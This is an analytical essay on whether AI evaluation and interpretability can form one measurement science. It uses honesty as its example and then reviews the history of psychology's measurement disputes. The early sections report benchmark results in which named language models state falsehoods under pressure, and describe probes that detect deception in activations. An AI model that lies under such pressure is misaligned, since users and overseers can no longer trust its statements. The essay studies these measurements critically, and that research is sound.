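# Whether AI evaluation and interpretability can become a single measurement science

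## What the methods measure and what unifying them would mean

AI evaluation studies what AI systems can do, what they tend to do, and what effects their use has. Most of it is behavioural, meaning that researchers give a system tasks or questions and score its outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and red teaming is a search for inputs that make a system behave badly. Interpretability is a separate field that studies the computations inside AI systems, especially large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to establish what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output.

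Researchers in both fields attach words like "reasoning" and "deception" to the numbers they obtain. These words name constructs, which are properties that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from what they can observe. The two fields developed separately and have different habits for deciding when such an inference is sound. People disagree about whether the fields could share one science of measurement, partly because they mean different things by the question. Honesty is a good running example because researchers have tried to measure it with pressure tests, questionnaires and classifiers on activations.

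### Three instruments for honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by putting models under pressure to lie. Each of its 1,500 items centres on a checkable proposition, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt asks the model for a text, such as a press statement, in a situation where a false claim would serve the purpose. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. They take a consistent set of neutral answers as the model's belief, B. A second language model judges what position each response takes on the proposition, and a program compares B with S, the statement under pressure. If S differs from B, the item counts as a lie.

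The evaluation measures how often a model lies. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%. But that score includes evasive answers and items on which the model shows no stable belief, since neither counts as a lie. No model was explicitly honest on more than 46% of items, so more than a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's items must fall into these two categories. A stricter rule for evasion would give a very different score from the same transcripts.

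To call this rate a measure of honesty, one has to assume that the neutral answer is what the model "believes" in some useful sense, and that the model intends to mislead. Ren and colleagues built that intent into their scenarios but did not check for it item by item. A model that treats the prompt as playacting is not lying in the ordinary sense, though they tried to keep obvious fiction out. The judge also has to be right, and the final verdicts agreed with the team's own labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples. The team also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. That is encouraging, although it validates one instrument against another, the model's report about itself.

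Questionnaires rely entirely on self-report. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) gave language models the HEXACO-60, a personality inventory for people. Ten of its sixty items concern a trait called Honesty-Humility. The respondent rates each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the researcher reverses the ratings for items where agreement indicates less of the trait, then combines the ten answers into a score. For this score to measure a model's honesty, the model's statements about itself must carry information about its conduct elsewhere, and the items must correlate with one another in models as they do in people. The trait must also be the right one to measure, but Honesty-Humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and avoidance of greed, so a good part of the score has nothing to do with lying. *Human Psychometric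 Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) treats transparency as a further weakness of using human questionnaires on models, because it is easy to tell what an item is about and usually which answer looks better.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run the model on texts whose category they already know, such as true and false sentences or honest and deceptive arguments, record the activations at some layer, and fit the classifier to separate the two groups. In the simplest, linear case, its output for a new text is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Researchers can then classify the text by whether this number is above or below a threshold. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) separated deceptive from honest arguments with over 90% accuracy at best,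 and found 20 to nearly 100 different directions in activation space that could separate them, depending on the model.

The main assumption here is that the classifier detects truth or deceit, and not something that happened to accompany it in the training texts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe an earlier probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% once the test set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Many properties coincide with truth on any practical dataset, such as being easy to verify online. They therefore set four conditions before an internal representation counts as belief-like. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects, and actually used by the model in producing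 its output. Even then, a belief probe alone can't test honesty, because honesty also depends on whether what the model says matches what it represents as true.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) states the difficulty precisely for a common design, in which the model is expected to answer truthfully in every training example. The true answer and the answer the task prescribes are then always the same, so the training data cannot show which of the two the probe tracks. When the probe is applied to tasks that prescribe a false answer, the two differ on every trial. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The two readings of the probe use opposite labels for the same scores, so their AUROCs must add up to one. The same probe can therefore be very poor as a truth probe, at 0.1, and excellent as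 a prescribed-answer probe, at 0.9.

The three instruments could give conflicting results for the same model even if all of them worked correctly. A model might lie on a quarter of the pressure items, endorse every honest-sounding statement in a questionnaire, and have activations that separate true statements from false ones throughout.

### Readings, scales, reliability and validity

Philosophers have no agreed definition of measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, but most accept that it involves interacting with a concrete system to represent some aspect of it in abstract terms, such as classes or numbers. The entry also distinguishes an instrument's reading from a measurement outcome. A reading is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. An outcome is a claim about the thing measured,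 ideally with its uncertainty, such as "this object has a mass of 20±1 grams". Getting from a reading to an outcome requires a model of how the instrument works and what disturbs it. The finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted its neutral answer on 26.6% of MASK items summarizes readings, while the claim that it is more honest than Grok 2 is an outcome that depends on all the assumptions above.

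The type of scale determines how measurements can be compared and used in calculations. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types in the 1940s. A nominal scale only sorts things into classes. An ordinal scale ranks them, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not, because the zero is arbitrary (60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30). On a ratio scale, such as length in metres, ratios are meaningful too.

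Honesty instruments differ in the type of scale they produce. A lie rate is a proportion, and DeepSeek-V3, at 53.5%, lied twice as often on MASK as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This doesn't establish that it is half as honest, because a different mix of pressure prompts could change the ratio. Questionnaire answers appear to be ordinal, since nothing guarantees that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" equals the step before it, although averaging the answers treats the steps as equal. A probe's AUROC shows only how well it ranks examples, and applying a threshold reduces its scores to categories.

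Comparing results from instruments that use different scales takes care. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models questionnaires on 20 behavioural patterns, including the four Honesty-Humility facets, and put them in concrete scenarios where they had to choose, advise or act. Self-description and behaviour differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by 40 or more in a fifth of the cases. The direction of this finding is credible, but its size is harder to interpret because the difference was calculated by subtracting the frequency of a choice from a rescaled degree of agreement.

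Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. An instrument can do well on one form of reliability and poorly on another. When Liu and colleagues split their scenarios in half, the two halves gave nearly the same profile of a model (a correlation of 0.933). When they compared a model's profile across settings, such as deciding for itself and carrying out a task for a user, the correlation averaged 0.76 and went as low as 0.37. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) allows a rough comparison for the pressure test, because it also compares statements under pressure with previously elicited beliefs. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 68.99%, while the figure derived from Ren and colleagues' table is 73.4%. The items or the scoring may differ, so the four-point gap is only weak evidence about reliability.

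Repeating a measurement made with a probe has to include retraining the probe. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that good predictions from one trained model cannot establish that it stably measures a well-defined quantity. The paper proposes training several legitimate versions and checking whether they agree.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to, and a highly reliable measure can still lack it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits particular to language models, such as refusing too readily, and gave them 30 times each to 25 models. The answers fell into five scales with an internal consistency of at least .930 out of a maximum of 1, compared with .73 to .80 for the HEXACO-60 scales in people. Then 151 people rated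 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended behaviour. The correlation between self-report and human rating averaged .09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The questionnaire was therefore highly consistent but, with the partial exception of verbosity, did not measure how the models behave.

Some self-report questionnaires do predict behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a finer-grained questionnaire, given in the same session as the task, predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. When the questionnaire and task were given in separate sessions, it still predicted behaviour on an honesty task but not on a sycophancy task, which tests whether the model gives in to the user's opinion. Evidence of validity therefore applies to a particular instrument in a particular use. Theorists also disagree about what makes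 a measure valid, with some looking for a pattern of expected correlations and others for a real attribute that causes the scores.

### Six paradigms of behavioural evaluation

Pressure tests and questionnaires are a small sample of what evaluators do. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six paradigms, meaning groups of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions.

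Benchmarking gives every system the same test so that differences in score reflect differences between systems. ImageNet, for image recognition, is a classic example. "Evals", in the survey's narrower sense, test for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, often by red teaming. Construct-oriented work uses methods from psychometrics and cognitive science to estimate an underlying trait, such as a model's mathematical ability, from its answers to school tests. In exploratory studies, researchers start with a hunch about how a system reasons and design tasks that isolate that reasoning, much as an experimental psychologist would. Real-world impact studies are trials in which some participants have help from an AI system. TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) comes from software engineering and aims to establish bounds or guarantees on behaviour, mostly for systems like self-driving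 cars.

| Paradigm | Main purpose | Usual summary of results | What it reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Comparison | Average | Observations | 72 |
| Evals | Assurance, understanding | Worst case, average | Observations | 13 |
| Construct-oriented | Understanding | Function of task features such as difficulty | Constructs | 15 |
| Exploratory | Understanding | Average, manual inspection | Observations | 18 |
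| Real-world impact | Comparison | Average | Observations | 4 |
| TEVV | Assurance | Worst case | Observations | 10 |

The entries are typical values, and a few papers count in more than one row. The counts are not a census, because Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety, and they warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented.

Researchers from different evaluation paradigms can draw different conclusions from the same results because they summarise them differently. Imagine testing two models under pressure with equal numbers of mild and severe prompts. One lies 30% of the time under both. The other never lies under mild pressure and lies 60% of the time under severe pressure. A benchmark that averages the results would rank the models equally. An evaluator who cares about the worst case would find the second twice as bad. A construct-oriented researcher would model lying as a function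 of pressure, and could then estimate how often each model would lie at untested levels of pressure.

Psychometrics has a standard form for such functions, the Rasch model. It sets the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1−p)), equal to the respondent's ability minus the item's difficulty. Ability is a parameter that researchers estimate from many answers, and it should stay the same when the items change. Only researchers in the construct-oriented paradigm routinely estimate such quantities. Those in the other paradigms mostly report observed results, though TEVV researchers often define very formally what they are testing for.

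MASK is closest to a benchmark with the concerns of an eval, and the questionnaires are close to construct-oriented work. The probe has no row because Burden and colleagues define AI evaluation as "measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems" and their societal impact in order to inform decisions. They interpret this as excluding interpretability, which aims to understand a system's inner workings. They grant that such understanding may help to anticipate behaviour, but say they chose to concentrate their survey on work that measures behaviour directly. The boundary is contested, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts interpretability inside evaluation.

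### Four strengths of the claim

The statement "evaluation and interpretability can be unified" can mean any of four increasingly ambitious claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

In the weakest sense, unification means that the fields can share a vocabulary and a way of reporting. Even this would be useful, because people now use the same terms to mean different things. Burden and colleagues note that AI developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean tests of whether a system is safe to release, while businesses use the phrase to mean tests of whether it can automate a task. "Honesty" also has more than one meaning. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) measure it as calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that is overconfident about everything but never contradicts its own belief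 is dishonest by their measure and honest by MASK's.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), an example of work at this level, consolidates 730 recommendations from 52 studies into a framework that covers evaluations from design to publication. It deliberately preserves disagreements about practice. Researchers could use the same form to report a probe study and a pressure test that are otherwise unrelated.

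A stronger claim is that the fields can share rules of evidence, meaning standards for what a researcher must show before a score counts as a measurement. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and behavioural evaluators could accept the same three demands. For honesty, a common rule might require researchers to rule out the most plausible rival explanation for each instrument's results, though how they did so would vary. The pressure test might be picking up playacting, the questionnaire a preference for nice-sounding answers, and the probe the prescribed answer. Interpretability currently lacks such rules even for its own methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the metrics used for these methods as incompatible and proposes judging all the methods on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and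 human interpretability.

A still more ambitious claim is that different instruments can estimate shared quantities. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different numbers for the same temperature, and a formula converts one into the other. On this view, a lie rate, a questionnaire score and a probe output can likewise all estimate one underlying honesty, within stated margins of error. The physicist Percy Bridgman's operationalism, in its strict form, rules this out by definition because it holds that a concept is nothing more than the operations that measure it. Three procedures therefore give three concepts of honesty, though Bridgman did allow them a common name as long as their results agree. Realists about measurement think that instruments often agree because they respond to the same fact, and would take agreement as evidence of a single honesty.

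Agreement across models does not by itself show that two instruments measure the same thing. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Any two instruments that are sensitive to a model's size will therefore tend to correlate across a group of large and small models, whatever they measure. A better test is to change one thing inside a single model and see whether the readings from all the instruments change together. Liu and colleagues took a step toward this test when they added a computed direction to a model's activations and shifted its choices in scenarios that were new to it.

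The most demanding claim is that one theory can explain the results from all the instruments. For honesty, it would have to explain why a model with certain activations lies under certain pressures and describes itself as it does, and predict when its activations, behaviour and self-descriptions will disagree. Physics explains both thermometers and barometers but treats temperature and pressure as distinct quantities, so someone could expect a single theory of AI systems and still reject a single quantity called honesty. Ren and colleagues offer a small part of such an explanation. They used a model's choices between outcomes to compute how much value it places on honest conduct, and found that models that placed more value on it lied less. The correlation was moderate, and the account links one kind of behaviour to another without explaining how either relates to activations.

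## How psychology divided over measurement and tried to reunite

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether their instruments measure anything, and whether different instruments can measure the same thing. They divided over what counts as measurement, a dispute that began as a quarrel with physicists. They also disagreed about whether to study the mind by running experiments or by recording how people differ. Psychologists and their funders have since tried several ways to reunite the field, and the results are some of the best evidence on how a similar attempt might go for AI.

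### The British committee and Campbell's demand for addition

In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner claimed to have measured sensations. He looked for the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can notice, and counted each such step as one unit of sensation. Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that sensations do not add up, so it means nothing to call one ten times as intense as another. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) explains where Fechner's reasoning fails. Even if every step feels equal to the one before, it doesn't follow that two steps together make a difference twice as large, which has to be tested separately. Suppose a listener judges the difference between tones 1 and 2 equal to that between tones 5 and 6, and the difference between tones 2 and 3 equal to that between tones 6 and 7. If differences in loudness add,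 the listener must also judge the difference between tones 1 and 3 equal to that between tones 5 and 7. People's judgments could violate this, but Fechner saw no need to check.

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider whether "quantitative estimates of sensory events" are possible. An interim report in 1938 recorded no agreement, and the members asked for another year. By 1940 the 19 members had made little progress toward agreement. The American psychologist Stevens (1946) recounts this history in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He had a stake in the dispute because the committee had used his sone scale of loudness as its test case. To build the scale, Stevens and Hallowell Davis had listeners judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones, then assigned numbers so that a tone of 2 sones should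 sound twice as loud as a tone of 1.

The committee's physicists relied on Norman Campbell's theory of measurement, which Reese (1943) sets out in detail in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*. Campbell first required that experiments put the objects in order. If A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A must exceed C, and two objects count as equal only if they compare the same way with every third object. Some minerals cannot scratch each other yet differ in their power to scratch a third, so Campbell denied that hardness, as defined by scratching, is a magnitude.

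He then required a practical way of combining objects that behaves like addition. Write A′ for a second object equal to A, and likewise for B and C. The combination must satisfy four conditions:

- A + B is greater than A′
- A + B = B + A
- A + B = A′ + B′
- (A + B) + C = A′ + (B′ + C′)

The plus sign stands for a laboratory operation, such as putting two weights in the same pan of a balance, so an experiment could show the conditions to be false. Weights satisfy them, so a researcher can choose one weight as the unit, find its equal, put the two together, and assign the number 2 to whatever balances the pair. Density has no such operation, but Campbell allowed it as a derived magnitude because it equals mass divided by volume, and both of those add. Sensations were the hard case. Campbell was willing to count light from two sources falling on one surface as a physical combination, but brightness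 doesn't always meet the four conditions.

J. Guild took the most extreme position, writing that to stretch the word "measurement" over the psychologists' methods "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse". The psychologist R. J. Bartlett conceded that if measurement requires physically putting equal things together, then nobody can measure the intensity of a sensation. Reese disputed that premise, because Campbell's four conditions don't require putting things side by side. Counting satisfies all four even when some of the objects are in New York and the others in London, so he suspected that physicists had turned a habit of their own field into a law of measurement. I think Reese was right about this, but psychologists still had to find some operation on sensations that satisfies the four conditions.

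In the committee's final report, some members, perhaps all, said that new facts might change their minds, though no experimental method then in general use could establish such facts.

### Stevens changes the definition

Campbell had defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to scientific laws. Stevens, claiming only to paraphrase him, defined it as assigning numerals to objects or events "according to rules". Replacing laws with rules made the definition much easier to meet, because anyone can adopt a rule without having to show that a law about how objects combine is true. Under Stevens's definition, giving each football player a different number is measurement on a nominal scale, and he accepted that many people would find that absurd.

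Stevens replaced the question of whether psychologists measure with the question of which of his four types of scale they have. A scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers preserve the information they carry. A ratio scale allows only multiplying every value by a positive constant (x′ = ax). An interval scale also allows adding a constant (x′ = ax + b), an ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order, and a nominal scale allows any one-to-one relabelling. A statistic is appropriate for a scale if the conclusions drawn from it stay the same under every change the scale allows.

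This matters for questionnaires. Suppose two people answer 1 and 5 on a five-point item, and two others answer 2 and 3. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the five answers as 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9 keeps them in order but changes the averages to 5 and 6.5, so the second pair now has the higher average. If the answers carry only order, comparing the averages is not informative. Stevens admitted that most scales widely used in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly, researchers should not average them. He accepted the practice anyway because it often led to fruitful results.

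The new definition rested on Stevens's version of operationalism, which he had been developing at Harvard since the mid-1930s. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* describes how he adapted Bridgman's doctrine so that psychologists could rely on the structure of their procedures and no longer had to show that the properties themselves were additive. *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* adds that he considered every operation to be ultimately an act of discrimination, such as telling two tones apart. On that view, a loudness scale needs public, repeatable judgments but no further proof that loudness is a quantity.

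Stevens also had an argument against Campbell that doesn't depend on operationalism. He pointed out that someone with three suitably built balances could make a set of standard weights without ever placing two weights in the same pan. Physical addition is therefore only one way to construct a ratio scale. Psychologists might find another, but the argument doesn't show that they had.

Psychologists adopted Stevens's definition of measurement almost universally. Michell searched a large European university's psychology library and found 44 books that defined measurement, published between the early 1950s and the early 1990s. Of these, 39 used a definition of Stevens's form, the assignment of one thing to another according to something. None of the 44 gave a definition resembling the one in physics, where to measure is to estimate the ratio of a magnitude to a unit.

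### Conjoint measurement

Mathematics provided a better answer to Campbell. In *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that researchers can find additive structure without physically combining anything, if two factors jointly produce an effect and the effects can be ordered. Test performance is a natural example because it depends on the person's ability and the item's ease.

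Here is an invented example. Three children each attempt many versions of three kinds of item, and the table shows how often they succeed.

| | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Ben | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Cal | 58% | 40% | 20% |

Ann beats Ben and Ben beats Cal on every item, and every child finds X easiest and Z hardest. Suppose performance rises with the sum of two numbers, one for the child's ability and one for the item's ease. Ann does better on Y (70%) than Ben does on X (60%), so Ann + Y > Ben + X. Ben does better on Z (50%) than Cal does on Y (40%), so Ben + Z > Cal + Y. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling Ben and Y gives Ann + Z > Cal + X. But Ann succeeds on Z only 55% of the time and Cal succeeds on X 58% of the time, so no choice of numbers can fit this table, even though it ranks the children consistently.

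This test is called double cancellation. Luce and Tukey proved that if the data pass it and meet some further conditions, both factors have interval scales with a common unit. Roughly, the further conditions are that a change in one factor can always offset a change in the other, and that no difference is infinitely larger than another. The result applies directly to Charles Spearman's theory of intelligence, in which a test score is the sum of a general ability and an ability specific to the subject. In a review of a book by Michell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi agrees with him that the mathematics shows how Spearman's theory could be wrong about ability being a quantity. Shalizi writes that one would expect psychologists to have checked, and that they conspicuously did not.

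Norman Cliff, a psychologist, wrote in 1992 of "the revolution that never happened". One practical obstacle is that Luce and Tukey's conditions concern exact order, but real percentages come with sampling error, so Cal's three-point lead over Ann in the example could be luck. *Understanding Measurement in Light of Its Origins* points out that physicists arrived at their measures by using substantive theories to design instruments, not by checking axioms of this kind. If psychology lacks such theories, satisfying the axioms might not help it much.

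### Michell's charge

Michell argues in the 1997 paper that anyone who wants a quantitative science has two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether the attribute is a quantity, and the instrumental task is to build procedures for measuring it. He uses this history to accuse psychologists of going straight to the instrumental task. They skipped testing the hypothesis that the attribute is a quantity, which could be false, since an attribute can have an order, with more and less of it, and still have no additive structure.

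He put the charge more strongly in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008). He calls a science pathological when its mainstream accepts a hypothesis without seriously testing it and doesn't recognise that it has done so. He argues that psychologists did this because they needed numbers to look scientific and, after the Second World War, to win grants. His claims about what textbooks include and omit are much easier to check than his claims about motives. Neither set of claims shows that abilities and traits are not quantities, and Michell doesn't say that they do. In his view, a psychometrician would only have to say openly that the quantitative hypothesis is an assumption, which someone will have to investigate, to stop doing pathological science.

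The most serious reply concerns item response models, which include the Rasch model. These models assume that the trait is quantitative, and researchers routinely check whether they fit the data. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argued that these checks do test that assumption, though only together with the model's other assumptions, and that no science tests its hypotheses one at a time. Michell answers that a good fit is weak evidence when the test's makers have discarded the items that fitted badly, because with enough discarding they could make a test that fits any model. This is a fair criticism of how tests are built, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when a model fits items that nobody selected for fit.

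*Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* describes the question of whether psychological attributes are quantities as far from settled. Many uses of tests need only a ranking, as Michell notes when he discusses models that rank people without claiming to measure them. An AI evaluator who wants to know which of two models is more honest also needs only a ranking, but a report that honesty has improved by 20% requires honesty to be a quantity.

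### Cronbach's two disciplines

The second division was mainly over where researchers look for variation. Lee Cronbach described it in his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Cronbach, 1957). Experimental psychologists change the conditions and observe what happens, whereas correlational psychologists study how existing differences between people, groups or species are related. An experimenter might give two groups different amounts of practice and compare their average scores, while a correlational researcher would give everyone the same test and ask why the scores differ.

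Each side treated what the other studied as error. An experimenter wants everyone under the same condition to respond alike and so counts individual differences as "error variance", while a correlational researcher wants everyone to face the same condition and so counts variation in conditions as error. The two groups had trained together at the start of the century, but by 1957 a student could finish a doctorate in experimental psychology without any graduate training in test theory. Cronbach cited a survey in which psychologists chose the historical figures who had contributed most to the field. Their esteem for experimenters correlated −.80 with their esteem for people who used correlational methods.

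Cronbach thought this hurt both sides. His main example of how they could help each other was construct validation, which he had worked out with Paul Meehl and others. A theory of anxiety predicts that some groups will be more anxious than others, which correlational methods can check. It also predicts that anxiety will rise in certain situations, which takes an experiment to check. Testers therefore needed experiments to know what their tests measured. Experimenters usually relied on a single measure of response, but no single measure captures a construct cleanly. They also had no systematic way of classifying the situations they created. When Cronbach reanalysed physiological data from four stressful conditions, he found that a mental test seemed to put the body in the same state as plunging a foot into ice water.

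Cronbach wanted a united discipline that would study interactions between people and conditions. He described an experiment by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna, in which some children watched a film about a small boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, and others read the text of its soundtrack. On average the two groups understood about equally well, so an experimenter would have reported no effect. But scores on a general mental test correlated .77 with how much children learned from the film, and only .30 with how much they learned from the text. Neither discipline alone would have found this difference. Cronbach also drew the practical lesson that a test that predicts success equally well under two treatments doesn't help in choosing between them, however accurate it is.

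*Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Cronbach, 1975) reported that the hybrid discipline was flourishing but no longer seemed sufficient, because interactions can involve more than two variables. If the best teaching method depends on a pupil's ability, that dependence may itself vary with the subject, the teacher, the pupil's age and the year. Ten variables allow 45 pairwise interactions, 120 three-way and 210 four-way, and a study large enough to detect the pairwise interactions will usually be far too small to detect the rest.

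Cronbach also came to doubt that the findings would last. "Generalizations decay", he wrote, in a passage that Hogarth (1985), in *Why Bother with Experiments?*, quotes at length. Unlike a true statement about electrons, which stays true, a true statement about people describes the current situation well at first, then explains less and less, and is finally valid only as history. He argued that the more open a system is to outside influence, the shorter the half-life of the relations found in it. He advised researchers to reverse their usual priorities, describe each setting carefully, and take exceptions as seriously as the rule. Hogarth disagreed in part. He thought early generalisations are useful as working hypotheses, because researchers need something to test in the next setting. Both positions leave room for shared methods, but they give less reason to expect that a merger would produce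 a small set of stable laws.

### Many constructs, and measures that disagree

Psychologists did not settle on common constructs either. Two of the resulting errors have old names. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they differ because their names do. "Grit", meaning perseverance and passion for long-term goals, is a well-known possible example of the jangle fallacy. *Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017), a meta-analysis, estimated its correlation with conscientiousness, a much older personality construct, at .84.

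In *A Fragmented Field* (2025), Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues studied how fragmented psychology is by merging two large databases in which the American Psychological Association has tracked constructs, measures and research over 30 years. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year, that most of the measures are rarely used, and that fragmentation is increasing. Malte Elson, Ian Hussey and others from the same team had already complained, in *Psychological Measures Aren't Toothbrushes* (2023), that researchers are reluctant to use anyone else's measures. In *Defragmenting psychology* (2025), the team argues that fragmentation hinders cumulative knowledge.

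Iliescu, Greiff and Ziegler take a more relaxed view. They accept that new measures are sometimes a sign of questionable research practices, but they think that variety also helps theories develop and that restricting it could slow progress. Counting measures cannot settle this, because a count doesn't distinguish needless duplicates from real improvements. The low rate of reuse is harder to defend, because even a better measure contributes little if nobody uses it again.

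Research on self-control illustrates the jingle problem. On questionnaires, people report whether they resist temptation. In laboratory tasks, they must suppress a habitual response, for example to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. *A Meta-Analysis of the Convergent Validity of Self-Control Measures* (Duckworth and Kern, 2011) combined 282 samples totalling more than 33,000 participants. The average correlation was .27 across all types of measure, but only about .10 between self-report questionnaires and tasks like the ink-colour one.

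Part of the explanation goes back to Cronbach. Experimenters keep a task if nearly everyone shows the effect, which means that people differ little on it, and a task on which people differ little cannot rank them reliably. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) called this *The Reliability Paradox* after retesting people on seven classic tasks and finding reliabilities from 0 to .82, most of them surprisingly low. Unreliability weakens any correlation by a known amount:

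observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

With a reliability of .50 for the task and .85 for the questionnaire, an observed correlation of .10 implies a true one of about .15. So noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement, unless the tasks are much noisier than that. The questionnaires and tasks probably measure different things, such as how people usually manage temptation in daily life and how well they can override a response in half a second.

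### One matrix for genes, circuits, behaviour and self-report

The US National Institute of Mental Health made a more ambitious attempt at unification with its Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC, which Thomas Insel and colleagues introduced in 2010. Psychiatric diagnoses group people loosely by symptoms. A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. The institute wanted researchers to study basic functions, such as response to threat or working memory, across diagnoses.

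It arranged these functions in a matrix, with a row for each construct and a column for each kind of evidence: genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report. A further column lists experimental tasks. To enter the matrix, a construct needed evidence both that it is a real behavioural function and that some brain circuit carries it out. The columns for circuits, behaviour and self-report correspond roughly to the probe, the pressure test and the questionnaire used to measure honesty.

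RDoC changed what researchers proposed and how they described it. It gave neuroscientists and clinical psychologists a common list of constructs, and the institute's grants gave them a reason to use it. A harder test is whether the measures in a row correlate. In *Failure to Identify Robust Latent Variables of Positive or Negative Valence Processing Across Units of Analysis*, Peng and colleagues (2021) looked for factors common to several kinds of measurement in two of RDoC's domains, which cover responses to rewarding and to aversive situations. They found no robust ones. Questionnaires tended to correlate with other questionnaires, and physiological measures with other physiological measures. The institute eventually removed individual genes from the genes column because findings about single candidate genes had replicated so poorly.

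Defenders of RDoC can reasonably argue that noisy tasks would hide real agreement, and that a decade or so is not long for a project of this kind. Still, the matrix itself gave researchers little help when its columns disagreed. It had places for a circuit finding and a self-report finding about the same construct, but no rules for how much each should count or when a conflict between them should split the row in two.

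### Mandated scales

Research funders tried something more modest for depression and anxiety, where studies used so many questionnaires that their results were hard to compare. In *The 52 Symptoms of Major Depression* (2017), Eiko Fried compared seven common depression scales and found that together they covered 52 symptoms, 40 percent of which appeared on only one scale. Two trials could therefore both report that a treatment reduced depression even though they had asked about rather different symptoms.

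In 2020, the National Institute of Mental Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, began requiring the researchers they fund to use a few common measures. For adults, these were the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. Researchers could still add other scales.

Praveetha Patalay and Fried accepted that the field had a problem, but argued in *Prescribing Measures* (2021) that a mandate could make it worse. A short questionnaire that works for screening may be a poor choice for tracking change or studying causes, and a scale that suits one population may not suit another. They also worried that a required scale would discourage work on better ones, and that researchers would come to treat its score as depression itself. The PHQ-9 gives some support to these worries. One item asks about trouble sleeping or sleeping too much,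 so an insomniac and someone who sleeps 14 hours a day can give the same answer. The total score combines this answer with those about mood, appetite and concentration, as though they were interchangeable amounts of one thing.

The mandate makes studies comparable in a basic way, since more of them now report a score from the same questions, but it can't ensure that the score means the same thing in each study. Fried and colleagues (2016) found that four common depression rating scales did not measure the same thing in the same patients before and after treatment, judging by how the symptoms correlated. A less restrictive option is to convert scores between questionnaires. Wahl and colleagues (2014) used an item response model to place 11 depression questionnaires on a common metric, so that researchers can use a score on one to estimate a score on another. This lets researchers keep using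 different questionnaires, but it assumes that they all measure one quantity, an assumption that Michell says nobody has tested.

### What economists did instead

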